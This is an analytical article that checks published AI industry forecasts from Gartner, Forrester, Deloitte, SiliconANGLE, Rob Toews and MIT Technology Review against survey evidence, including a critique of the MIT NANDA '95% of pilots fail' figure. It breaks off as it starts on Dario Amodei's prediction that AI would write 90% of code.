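The best-known Gartner figure about AI is a misquotation. Gartner (2018) predicted in February that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. The prediction appeared in the middle of a press release whose headline news was that 4% of chief information officers (CIOs, the executives who run a company's technology) had implemented AI and another 46% planned to.

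Even the original claim could not be graded, because it did not specify how much error counted as an "erroneous outcome". Nearly every AI system makes some mistakes, and a fraud detector that wrongly blocks one customer in a thousand may still save a bank a lot of money. The true figure could be close to 100% if one biased mistake is enough, but it is probably far lower if the project's main result has to be wrong. Somebody would also have to trace each error to bias.

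Others began retelling Gartner's prediction almost at once. In *Why does Gartner predict up to 85% of AI projects*, a post on the blog of the software company BMC, Kidd reported that 85% of AI projects "won't deliver" and that out of 20, "only three will succeed". Kidd attributed this to the risk of replacing old systems, confusion about AI and a shortage of experts, and hardly mentioned bias. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, a book chapter, traces the popular version to the 2018 press release and attributes the difference to "poetic license".

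The misquotation was still in use in August 2025, when the consultant Samir Sharma wrote in *85 Percent of Data & AI Projects Fail!* that "Gartner loves to headline it". Sharma was defending failure, arguing that companies run pilots to kill bad ideas early. By then, the misquotation presented the forecast as a finding and left out its 2022 end date.

Gartner has since measured failure more directly. In November and December 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders of infrastructure and operations, the departments that keep a company's computers running. They reported that 28% of their AI use cases fully succeeded and 20% failed outright. The other half or so fell in between, so the failure rate is 20% if those count as successes and 72% if they don't. *'Volume is not value' when it comes to AI* (Gibson, October 2026) reported another Gartner survey, in which an AI use case had a one in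 five chance of success.

So "85% fail" is roughly right if anything short of full success counts as failure. That doesn't show that the 2018 prediction was right, because neither survey was about bias.

### Abandoned generative AI projects

In July 2024 Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon "at least 30%" of generative AI projects after proof of concept. A proof of concept is a small trial that shows whether an idea works before a company builds the full system. Gartner listed the causes as poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value.

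Thirty per cent is not high compared with the base rate. In a survey by Gartner (2024) of 644 respondents in America, Germany and Britain at the end of 2023, an average of 48% of AI projects reached production, meaning regular use. Gartner published that figure less than three months before the forecast. Some of the other 52% were probably still under way, and companies may have dropped some before the proof of concept. But anyone who knew the survey could have guessed that companies would drop more than 30% of generative AI projects after that stage.

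The main outside evidence comes from *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) by S&P Global, a financial data company. The average organisation in its survey scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before production, and the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The 1,006 respondents were mid-level and senior staff in North America and Europe, according to an earlier S&P Global summary (2025).

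Neither number is a direct test of Gartner's forecast. S&P Global ran the survey from 21 October to 25 November 2024, more than a year before Gartner's deadline. It asked what percentage of all AI projects, including older kinds such as pattern recognition, the organisation abandoned "to the best of your knowledge".

The 46% is also an average over companies, while Gartner's 30% is a share of projects. With $n_i$ proofs of concept at company $i$, of which it abandons $a_i$, and $N$ companies, the two quantities are

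$$\text{S\&P Global: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{a_i}{n_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Gartner: } \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

If a small firm abandons 3 of its 4 projects and a large one abandons 10 of its 100, the average rate across the two firms is 42.5%, but only 12.5% of all their projects (13 of 104) were abandoned. S&P Global's figure therefore overstates the share of projects abandoned if small companies give up more often, and understates it if large companies do.

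The 42% is even less comparable to Gartner's prediction because it is the share of companies that drop more than half of their projects, not a share of projects. A company that abandons 45% of its projects would not count toward it, though that rate is well above Gartner's threshold.

Journalists and consultants have often missed these differences. Lazzaro (2025), in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*, reported in Fortune that the share had jumped from 17% in 2024 to 42% "so far this year". But the chipmaker AMD hosts a reprint of S&P Global's report dated 13 January 2025, less than two weeks into the year.

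*The GenAI abandonment landscape*, by the hotel consultancy Horwath HTL, went further and concluded that Gartner's 30% "was a low estimate". Its evidence was the S&P Global figures and a 95% failure rate from a report with MIT's name on it. Wiblin (2026) criticises that report as opaque and written by people who develop or sell the remedy it recommends. Horwath HTL also misread Gartner's press release. Gartner had reported average revenue gains of 15.8% among business leaders it surveyed, but Horwath HTL wrote that "15.8% saw revenue increases".

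Gartner later reported its own outcome for the forecast, claiming on its 2026 web page *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* that companies had abandoned at least 50% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. The page lists the same four causes as the forecast, almost word for word, and gives no sample or method for the 50%. In Computer Weekly's *Why 50% of GenAI projects fail*, the Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran repeated the claim as something that "Gartner research found". In a January 2026 webinar, *The Top 10 Reasons Why GenAI Projects Fail*, Gartner said instead that more than half of projects "stall before reaching production", which differs from abandonment because a company can restart a stalled project.

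Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reported in November that more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This share would include a firm that dropped only one project out of fifty.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's forecast | Generative AI projects that companies abandon after proof of concept | By end of 2025 | At least 30% |
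| S&P Global | All AI proofs of concept, averaged over companies | Late 2024 | 46% |
| S&P Global | Companies that abandon most of their AI initiatives | Late 2024 | 42% |
| Gartner | Generative AI projects that companies abandoned after proof of concept | By end of 2025 | At least 50%, no method given |
| Hale | Firms that have abandoned AI projects over unclear goals | Reported November 2026 | Over half |

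The prediction was very probably correct, since every relevant figure is well above 30%. It deserves little credit because of the base rate and because "at least" meant no high figure could have proved it wrong. Nobody has checked whether the four causes were the real ones.

Gartner's analysts have made the same kind of prediction before and since. Gartner (2022) predicted that companies would delay or cancel half of their existing AI deployments in finance departments by 2024, and there seems to be no published follow-up. Large software projects are so often late that a prediction that counts delays is easy to meet. Gartner (2025) expects companies to cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma described most of these projects as early experiments driven mostly by hype, and companies eventually end most early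 experiments.

### Did search volume fall by a quarter?

In February 2024 Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 as people took their questions to AI chatbots. The press release has no baseline year, no data source and no definition of "volume". It's also unclear whether "by 2026" means the start or end of the year.

The ambiguity caused confusion within a day. Danny Goodwin, an editor at the search marketing trade site Search Engine Land, titled his report *Will traffic from search engines fall 25% by 2026?*, but traffic from search engines means visits to other websites, which can fall while people search as much as ever. Goodwin also complained that analyst firms are rarely called out for mistakes "because people rarely go back and check". His example was Gartner's prediction that half of consumers would abandon or limit their use of social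 media by 2025, which the firm later softened.

Goodwin did go back and check, working with the marketing agency Fractl (2026). They used Semrush data to analyse 1,010,848 search terms, each with at least 10,000 searches a month. The terms covered eight industries and 35.4 billion searches a month. Fractl compared April 2026 with a year earlier and classed a term as declining if its volume had fallen by more than 15%, and growing if it had risen by more than 15%.

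Fractl announced that Gartner's predicted 25% drop "has already been surpassed", citing a figure of 29%. But 29% is the share of search volume that belongs to declining terms (10.29 billion of 35.4 billion searches), not the fall in total volume. If every declining term had lost a fifth of its searches and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by about 7%.

Fractl also reported that total demand was "essentially flat", with a net change of +16.8 million searches. This figure appears to be the difference between the growing terms' 10.31 billion searches and the declining terms' 10.29 billion, which doesn't measure the change in total demand. For example, if one term fell from 200 searches to 100 in a year and another rose from 50 to 100, the declining and growing groups would now be the same size, but the total would have fallen from 250 to 200.

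Fractl's other figures allow a rough upper limit. The average declining term lost 41% of its searches. Assume that this also holds by volume, that growing terms gained only the minimum 15%, and that all the remaining terms lost 15%, the most they could lose and still count as stable. The volume a year earlier, in billions of searches a month, would then have been

$$\frac{10.29}{1-0.41} + \frac{10.31}{1.15} + \frac{14.8}{0.85} \approx 17.4 + 9.0 + 17.4 = 43.8$$

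A fall from 43.8 billion to 35.4 billion is 19%, and the real fall was probably much smaller, since these assumptions are the worst possible at each step. But Fractl's data covers only one of the two years since the forecast, and the sample leaves out rare searches, such as long questions that few people phrase the same way.

Fractl reports that 40.7% of the terms are declining, but its 285,489 declining terms are only 28% of 1,010,848. The percentage fits a sample of about 700,000, and Fractl does not explain the difference. PPC Land (2026), a news site about advertising, noticed that the 29% obscured something but still opened its article by saying that search volume had "declined 29 percent".

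Evidence about searching as a whole points the other way. Datos' *Predicted 25% Drop In Search Volume Remains Unclear*, an early check of browsing data from 2023, found no appreciable shift. Google's share of visits to four search and AI sites went from 91.5% to 90.7% over the year. Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025*, a summary of newer data from Datos and the research firm SparkToro, reports that AI tools accounted for only 0.77% of American desktop activity by December 2025, while the share going to traditional search engines had risen. This data excludes AI use on phones.

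Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google's search business, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that people were "searching more than ever". She has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but she also has the best data. Gartner (2026) surveyed 377 American consumers in the summer of 2025 and concluded that generative AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels". In Fractl's survey of 1,004 consumers, 70% said they used AI tools more than they had a year earlier, and 17% said they used search engines less.

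The prediction is therefore best graded a miss, although the missing definition leaves Gartner some room to dispute that. Gartner's analysts were right that people would ask chatbots many questions, but they assumed each question would replace a search. Most people seem to have started using chatbots in addition to search.

Website owners may feel that the prediction came true anyway. News publishers' page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). One reason is that Google now often answers the question itself with an AI summary at the top of the page, so people can search without visiting a publisher's site.

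The loss varies widely between sites. Graphite's *Five Percent* found that visits from search engines to the 40,000 largest American websites fell by only 2.5% in 2025, based on data from the web-analytics company Similarweb. These figures are relevant to a different, still open Gartner prediction that websites will lose half or more of their unpaid search traffic by 2028.

### Generative AI in 80% of enterprises

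Gartner (2023) predicted in October 2023 that by 2026 more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or programming interfaces, deployed applications with generative AI in regular operation, or both. It put the 2023 share at less than 5%.

This wording is very easy to meet. A company qualifies if one programmer has sent a single question to a model through its API, or if the company has switched on the AI assistant in its office software. Staff who use a chatbot without permission might count too. In S&P Global's data from late 2024, 19% of employees used unsanctioned tools.

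The 5% starting point also looks too low. In Gartner's survey from the last quarter of 2023, which also gave the 48% figure for projects, 29% of respondents said their organisations had deployed generative AI and were using it. The survey may have reached more advanced companies than average, but predicting a rise to 80% from 29% is still much less bold than predicting one from 5%.

Among organisations that invest in AI, S&P Global's surveys found that 41% had put generative AI into use by late 2023 and 60% by late 2024. If the share kept rising by 19 points a year, it would have reached 79% in late 2025 and well over 80% during 2026. The organisations had expected only 47% by the end of 2024, so their forecast was too low, whereas other forecasters tend to be too optimistic.

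Official statistics cover a much broader group of businesses and give much lower numbers. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms with ten or more employees whether they use any AI technology. About 20% did in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 55%. Eurostat counts only actual use by the business, so a single past experiment wouldn't qualify.

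Whether the prediction came true therefore depends on what counts as an enterprise. If every small firm counts, it failed by a wide margin. For large organisations, which make up most of Gartner's clients, it was probably correct, but only because even limited use counted as having "used" AI. In the 2026 survey mentioned above, only 22% had scaled AI across several business units.

In August 2025 Gartner's analysts similarly predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include AI agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The deadline has not passed, but the claim probably won't be settled even then, because there is no register of the world's enterprise applications. A grader would also have to decide whether to count an agent offered as an optional extra, and whether a giant accounting system and a small holiday planner each count as one application.

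### The hype cycle

Gartner's most famous forecasting tool is the hype cycle, a yearly chart that shows how expectations of a technology change over time, using a single curve that every technology is supposed to follow. After an "innovation trigger", such as a striking demonstration, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when the technology disappoints people. A technology that survives climbs a "slope of enlightenment" as companies learn what it is good for, and ends on a "plateau of productivity", where it is in ordinary use. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve and estimate how many years it needs to reach the plateau.

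Gartner has a separate chart for generative AI. In 2023 its analysts put foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, at the peak. In 2024 they put cloud AI services in the trough, according to Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024).

The curve is hard to test because its vertical axis, expectations, has no unit. Most people who have tried look at whether technologies move along it at all. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts for emerging technologies since 2000 and found that more than 50 of about 200 technologies appeared only once. Very few went through all the stages in roughly the expected order. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never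 come out. So the curve fits some successes well in hindsight, but knowing that a technology is in the trough does little to help a buyer predict whether it will recover.

Generative AI fits the curve only partly. S&P Global found mild disappointment between late 2023 and late 2024, as the share of organisations reporting a positive effect on revenue growth fell from 81% to 76%, and on managing costs from 79% to 74%. But adoption rose from 41% to 60% over the same period. A company that took "trough" as a signal to wait would have fallen behind competitors that kept buying.

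The charts also contain predictions with dates. In 2024 Gartner's analysts expected "composite AI", the combination of several AI techniques in one system, to be standard within two years. On a loose reading this has come true, since many current AI agents combine a language model with a search engine, fixed rules and ordinary programs. But almost any large system mixes techniques, so the prediction would be hard to get wrong, and there is no count of how many systems do so.

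### The verdicts, and what Gartner says the predictions are for

| Prediction and deadline | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million workers with a "robo-boss" by 2018 | Hit | Uber alone had 3.9 million drivers |
| Machines write 20% of business content by 2018 | Miss, perhaps a late hit | The technology was not ready |
| Autonomous agents in 5% of transactions by 2020 | Miss | Still far below 5% in 2026 |
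| 25% of customer service operations with virtual assistants by 2020 | Unresolvable | "Across engagement channels" has no data |
| AI creates 2.3 million jobs and eliminates 1.8 million in 2020 | Unresolvable | No way to isolate AI's effect |
| 80% of AI projects remain "alchemy" through 2020 | Unresolvable | No definition |
| 85% of AI projects give erroneous outcomes through 2022 | Unresolvable | No definition |
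| 80% fewer missing people by 2023 | Miss | American reports fell by 8% |
| 20 million fewer American emergency visits by 2023 | Unresolvable | No way to isolate AI's effect |
| Half of finance AI deployments delayed or cancelled by 2024 | Unresolvable | No outcome data |
| At least 30% of generative AI projects abandoned by end of 2025 | Hit | All available figures are higher |
| Search volume down 25% by 2026 | Miss | No sign of such a fall in total searches |
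| Over 80% of enterprises have used generative AI by 2026 | Hit | For large companies, on a generous wording |
| Composite AI standard by 2026 | Unresolvable | No definition or count |
| 40% of enterprise applications with agents by end of 2026 | Open | No register of applications |
| Over 40% of agent projects cancelled by end of 2027 | Open | Deadline has not passed |

Of the 14 predictions whose deadlines have arrived, three are hits, four are misses and seven are unresolvable. The hit rate is 3/7 (43%) among the resolved predictions, or 3/14 (21%) if the unresolvable ones count as failures. These are mostly famous or striking claims from much longer lists, so the rates are a poor estimate of Gartner's overall accuracy. The large share of unresolvable predictions is more informative. For most of those seven, it was clear at publication that no survey would ever settle the claim.

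Gartner's leaders have never presented the predictions mainly as forecasts to score. Daryl Plummer, who introduced the lists for 2016, 2018 and 2019, said the 2016 list would draw people into questions about "what it means to be human in a digital world". In 2018 he hoped that CIOs would find "practical actions" in the chaos of new technology. Duncan likewise said the point is "not to be right". The predictions also advertise Gartner's services. On the page about the 50% failure rate, Gartner invites readers to "Talk to us" about how to avoid failure.

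Gartner also tells clients to use the numbers as planning assumptions, but a forecast can be correct and still be bad for planning. A company that took "at least 30%" literally in 2024 and budgeted for three failures in ten would have run short if Gartner's later figure of 50% is correct. A marketing department that cut its search budget by a quarter because of the 2024 forecast would have prepared for a fall that didn't happen. Fractl thinks the search figure appeared in many strategy memos.

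## Forrester, Deloitte and the press: publishers that grade their own lists

Gartner rarely reviews its old predictions in public. Its competitor Forrester does so every autumn, just before it releases a new list, and several news outlets and investors review theirs around the new year. These reviews save outsiders a lot of checking, but the reviewers decide which of their own predictions to include, which evidence to use and how strict to be.

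### Forrester's verdicts on AI

Forrester's public reviews, *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2024?* and *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*, cover six predictions each. Only four of the twelve are about what companies would do with AI. The rest concern subjects such as TikTok, satellite internet and advertising in video games.

Forrester publishes far more predictions than the six with public verdicts. Its *Predictions 2026* list for AI alone contains five, and the firm released separate lists on technology leadership, cybersecurity, sustainability and Europe that autumn. If the 2025 lists were about as long, those five topics had about 25 predictions, so the six verdicts cover at most a quarter of them.

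For 2024, Forrester predicted that 60% of employees would get training in prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to an AI system. The reviewers called this a hit because 61% of information workers in Forrester's own survey had received "some degree of training on how to use AI for work". A grade of "partial" would be fairer, because the prediction covered all employees, not just information workers (roughly, people who do their jobs on a computer), and general AI training is not the same as training in prompting. Even among information workers, 61% is only one point above the threshold, so the claim holds only if nearly everyone with any AI training was taught to write prompts. In the same survey, 68% said they knew about prompt engineering, so at least 7% must have learned about it without any training.

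The reviewers were much stricter about the prediction that enterprise AI initiatives would boost productivity and creative problem-solving by 50%. They graded it a miss and wrote, "We let our bullishness on AI cloud our judgment on this one." Few publishers explain a mistake so frankly. But the reviewers reported only that the gain was "nowhere near 50%", so readers can't tell whether it was 2% or 20%. There is also no agreed measure of creative problem-solving, so nobody could have confirmed that half of the prediction.

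Forrester left one AI prediction from 2024 open. It had predicted that generative AI would produce the insights behind one in five new business-to-business products. A quarter of the product managers it surveyed said their organisations used generative AI to look for opportunities, but this is a share of organisations, not of product launches. Forrester's review for 2025 does not address the prediction.

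The only AI claim in the 2025 review was that three out of four companies that built "aspirational agentic architectures" on their own would fail. In these systems, AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little human help, work with a company's data and software. Forrester called the prediction a hit because most agents in regular use ran on software vendors' platforms and an MIT report had found that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. Forrester estimated that investments in agents were "in the same ballpark".

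Neither reason gives a failure rate for companies that build their own systems. Vendors' platforms may dominate because few companies tried anything else. The 95% figure covers all organisations, including those that bought their tools. Forrester's reviewers call "on their own" the key part of the prediction, but building alone made no difference if buyers fail as often as builders.

### Where the 95% came from

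The MIT report, *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, came from Project NANDA, a group with roots in the MIT Media Lab that develops technical standards for AI agents. It draws on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects, all carried out between January and June 2025. The report concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return, although companies had spent $30–40 billion on generative AI.

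Fortune (2025) made the figure famous on 18 August, and Forbes and Inc. soon ran similar headlines. In the coverage, "95% of organisations" became "95% of pilots". Wiblin says that the story contributed to a fall in the Nasdaq index, and that Fortune overstated the sample two- to threefold by reporting 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees.

The figure seems to come from a single chart about custom AI tools built for a specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had "successfully implemented" one. The other 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot at all. Among those that did, the success rate was

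$$\frac{5\%}{20\%} = 25\%$$

That is an ordinary result for pilot projects, close to the 28% of AI use cases that infrastructure leaders later told Gartner were full successes.

The same chart shows that 40% of organisations successfully implemented general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used AI tools for work. The report sets these uses aside because they mainly help individuals and don't show up in profits, and the headline leaves them out.

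Project NANDA's report also defines success in two ways. The body requires a tool to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, while the appendix requires only deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, pointed out that falling short of the stricter definition is not the same as "zero returns". *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Werbach as saying that he read the report several times and found no further support for the 95%. He asked Project NANDA to release the data or retract the report.

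The sample is also very small. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations. The Wilson interval used above for the State of AI Report runs from 2% to 16% for three out of 52. Only about ten of the organisations ran a pilot, so the interval for three successes among them is 11% to 60%.

Another pair of figures in the report seems to suit Forrester's prediction much better, but their meaning is unclear. According to the text, tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools that companies built themselves about 33%. That would put the failure rate for self-built tools at two in three, not far from Forrester's three in four. But a table in the report labels the same numbers as percentages "of deployments", and they add up to about 100%, as shares of a total should. If they are shares, they show only that two-thirds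 of the tools in use came from outside, not how often either kind fails.

Most critics also discussed motives. Raynovich called the report "propagandized clickbait" full of references to the technology the group promotes. Raynovich's own firm keeps a database of more than 130 companies that report gains from AI, which Raynovich admits is biased towards success. Marketing AI Institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, objected in *That Viral MIT Study Claiming 95% of AI Pilots Fail?* to the reliance on 52 interviews and the neglect of efficiency gains and cost savings. The second objection is only half right, because the report does describe companies that saved $2–10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts, though those savings fit badly with a headline about zero return.

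Defences of the 95% figure have been weak. Aditya Challapally, the report's lead author, told Fortune that general tools work well for individuals but stall inside companies because they don't learn how a company works. This explains why projects might fail but not how the report arrived at 95%. The report acknowledges in its appendix that its sample may not be representative and that six months may be too short to judge complex projects, which would understate the success rate. MIT did not stand behind the figure either. In December 2025 its media office described the report as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work" in which MIT researchers had taken part.

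The evidence supports the modest claim that by mid-2025 few of these organisations had a custom AI tool with a clear effect on the business. Other surveys found similar but less extreme results. Forrester reported in its AI predictions, released the same autumn as its review, that 15% of AI decision-makers had seen earnings rise because of AI over the past year, and that fewer than a third could connect AI's value to changes in profit and loss. It is odd that the review cited another organisation's 5% figure when Forrester had its own figure three times as high.

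Surveys can also give the opposite impression. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares the MIT headline with a Wharton report published ten weeks later, in which 75% of enterprises reported a positive return on generative AI. Much of the gap may come from the questions. A company that saves a little on translation could truthfully report a positive return to Wharton and still fall short of MIT's "marked and sustained" effect. Somebody grading the prediction that "most companies will see no return from AI" could therefore judge it right or wrong depending on which survey they used.

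Forrester's prediction about agents is best treated as unresolvable. According to the published verdicts, two of its four AI claims were hits, one was a miss and one was left open. Judged by their wording, one was partly right, one was a miss and two can't be resolved. Forrester doesn't seem to have publicly reviewed its 2026 list yet.

### Deloitte's forecast about agents

In its technology predictions for 2025, Deloitte forecast that 25% of enterprises using generative AI would deploy AI agents that year, rising to 50% by 2027. A summary of Deloitte's American release has "by 2025" instead of "in 2025". TrendWatching's *2025 by the numbers* reported a weaker version, in which a quarter of American companies using generative AI would launch "pilots or proofs of concept". A company can start a pilot without ever deploying anything, so the two versions could easily be graded differently.

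The most useful outcome data comes from SiliconANGLE, a technology news site that also publishes its own predictions. *Grading our 2025 enterprise technology predictions* (2025) cites a survey in which only 7% of respondents were not using AI agents, which would put adoption far above 25%. However, the site's analysts say that most of these products were assistants guided by a person, and that agents handling a whole process alone were very rare. Deloitte's definition requires software that completes tasks "with minimal human intervention", which would exclude many of the products in the survey.

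Deloitte later found in its State of AI report for 2026 that 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production. The figure matches the forecast by coincidence and doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the survey question covered every kind of AI experiment and set a threshold that the forecast never mentioned.

The forecast very probably came true for pilots, but it can't be judged for deployments without a survey that separates agents from assistants. The 2027 half is still open. Deloitte doesn't appear to have published a review of either part.

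Instead, Deloitte (2025) released a new list that November. It forecasts that the market for AI agents could reach $45 billion in 2030, "but only if" companies coordinate their agents properly. If the market turns out much smaller, Deloitte can say that companies didn't meet the condition. Deloitte hedged similarly in its list for 2025, which forecast that the share of new smartphones with generative AI "could exceed 30%". The new list also predicts that running AI models will account for two-thirds of all AI computing by 2026. This forecast is precise but hard to check, because the companies that own the chips rarely publish how they divide their use.

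### SiliconANGLE's letter grades

SiliconANGLE's analysts make their predictions each January with Erik Bradley of Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), a firm that surveys technology buyers. They try to make predictions they can check with a number or a yes or no, and they use ETR's surveys as evidence. The site discloses that many of the companies it discusses are sponsors or clients.

Its review of 2025 gives each of ten predictions a letter grade. Five are about AI, and the last column below gives a verdict on each, based on its grade and the reviewers' findings.

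| Prediction for 2025 | Grade | What the reviewers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "a-ha" moment for AI agents, because security and privacy worries slow adoption | A− | Mostly assistants that people guide | Hit |
| Companies that pulled work out of the cloud start talking about AI on their own premises | B+ | Few companies left the cloud, and no evidence on what they talked about | Unresolvable |
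| Running AI models at the "edge", on devices near the user, brings in real revenue | C+ | Much talk and some deals, but little revenue | Miss |
| AI strengthens software that automates routine office tasks and doesn't replace it | C+ | Some evidence, but not widespread | Miss |
| AI won't kill jobs in 2025 and will create them in the longer term | C− | Few companies blamed AI for hiring less, but headlines suggested otherwise | Unresolvable |

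The tally is one hit, two misses and two that can't be resolved, which looks much worse than the grades do. SiliconANGLE gave itself a B− overall, which is fair arithmetic, since its ten grades average 2.8 on the American four-point scale and a B− is worth 2.7. But a failed prediction graded C+ still earns 58% of full marks, more than the 50% that a partly correct prediction earns under the half-credit rule.

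The edge computing prediction was wrong because the forecasters took chip companies' talk as a sign of sales. The reviewers observed that these companies were all talking about edge computing, but that spending had not followed.

The analysts, by contrast, graded their jobs prediction more harshly than the evidence required. ETR's survey found, as they had expected, that only small shares of companies were slowing hiring or cutting staff because of AI. They marked themselves down because of news coverage and high unemployment among recent graduates, while admitting that AI's role was unclear.

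In SiliconANGLE's *Grading our 2024 enterprise technology predictions* (2024), the analysts give their own list "a solid B" overall but no letter grades for individual predictions. Seven of the ten predictions involved AI, and by their account five of those were right, one was partly right and one was on its way to coming true. The list falls short of their standard that predictions be testable. They headed one prediction with the claim that 45% of customers were shifting other budgets to pay for generative AI, but their review discusses which technology companies' shares had risen and never returns to the 45%.

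A year later the analysts wrote that their 2025 grade was better than "the C+ we got last year". They may have been thinking of another of the group's lists, or they may have remembered their published grade as lower than it was.

The analysts also asked ChatGPT to grade the predictions, and it gave them an A− overall. When asked to account for the difficulty of each prediction, it raised more grades than it lowered but kept the overall A−. It gave a B+ to the prediction that takeovers and stock-market listings would pick up, which the analysts had called "a bust". They thought the result was too lenient. A chatbot grading old predictions would at least need outcome data.

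SiliconANGLE's analysts took points off their 2024 predictions for not foreseeing the rise of AI agents, which became one of the main subjects of the following year's list. A hit rate doesn't include omissions, because it counts only the predictions that were made.

### Rob Toews's right and wrong

Rob Toews is a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures and writes a column for Forbes. His method is the simplest of any here. He makes ten predictions a year and marks each one "right" or "wrong", with a few paragraphs of reasons. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked five of the ten right.

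| Prediction for 2025 | Toews's verdict |
|---|---|
| Meta starts charging for its Llama models | Wrong |
| Scaling laws, the regular gains from more data and computing, turn up beyond text | Right |
| Donald Trump and Elon Musk fall out, with consequences for AI | Right |
| Web agents become the next big consumer use of AI | Wrong |
| Several serious efforts to put data centres in space take shape | Right |
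| An AI system passes a Turing test for speech | Wrong |
| Major progress on AI systems that build better AI systems | Right |
| AI labs shift their focus towards applications | Right |
| Robotaxis take at least 10% of ride-hailing in five American cities | Wrong |
| The first real AI safety incident | Wrong |

The wording of the predictions explains much of the result. Four of the five correct ones describe a general direction, such as efforts taking shape or companies changing focus, and only the quarrel between Trump and Musk needed a definite event. Three of the wrong ones also needed a definite event: Meta had to charge money, robotaxis had to reach a stated share, and an AI system had to go rogue. The prediction of "major progress" on AI that builds better AI counts as right even though Toews writes that "No one has gotten this to work yet," which is a very low bar for major progress.

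The space prediction deserves more credit than its loose wording suggests. Toews says readers mocked it more than any other, but within a year Google had announced a project to put its AI chips in orbit, and Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos were both backing the idea.

Toews sometimes grades more strictly than other forecasters would. According to the data firm YipitData, Waymo's share of ride-hailing in October 2025 was 24% in San Francisco, 16% in Phoenix, 13% in Los Angeles, 8% in Austin and 6% in Atlanta. The State of AI team's scale would count three cities out of five as a partial success, which would raise Toews's half-credit rate to 55%. Toews also did not count a case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack other organisations, because people had chosen the targets and the prediction was about a system that pursues its own goals.

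The miss on web agents is the most useful one for a forecaster because Toews was right about what companies would sell but wrong about how many people would use it. In 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, Anthropic launched a version of Claude for the Chrome browser, and several companies released AI browsers. Toews says these products look good in demonstrations but were not reliable enough for everyday use. SiliconANGLE's analysts also reported few truly autonomous agents, but they had predicted that security and privacy worries would be the obstacle. An A− for that prediction seems high, since nobody showed that those worries were the cause.

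### Magazines that pick trends

MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by MIT, publishes "What's next for AI" each January and opens it with a few lines on how the previous list did. The list names trends to watch but sets no thresholds. For 2024 the writers picked customised chatbots, AI-generated video, more versatile robots and a flood of AI-made election disinformation. They counted the first three as correct and admitted they were wrong about the last, since political deepfakes turned out to be rare. They counted all five of their 2025 trends as correct, with a reservation about one, serious competition for Nvidia. That makes seven hits, one partial hit and one miss across the nine trends.

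That is the best score of any outlet here and the least informative. Generative video, for example, was already improving quickly when the writers picked it. They also counted the chatbot prediction as correct because, they said, it described what people now call agents. The 2024 article was about tools that let people without programming skills customize a chatbot, which is a different product.

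The election miss is more revealing. The writers correctly predicted that the technology for convincing fakes would be cheap and widely available in 2024, but they wrongly assumed that campaigns and propagandists would use it on a large scale. Toews made much the same mistake with web agents.

The news site Semafor also reviews its technology predictions. It judged its 2025 list "mostly right" but conceded that it had missed some of the year's biggest developments. Its 2024 list missed the boom in data centres, which soon became one of the largest investment stories in the industry. The Information's *What We Got Right (and Wrong) in Our Predictions for 2025* is available only to subscribers, so most people who come across the predictions will never see how they turned out.

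## Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Other executives, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, also made predictions about AI and coding that year, but Amodei gave a number and a short deadline. Most of the reviewers in the last section gave each prediction only a sentence or two, but enough measurements now exist to check this one much more closely.

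### The words and the setting

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He expected this "in three to six months", and said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

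Amodei added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive for as long as they were needed for such tasks. He thought AI would eventually do those too, but gave no date.

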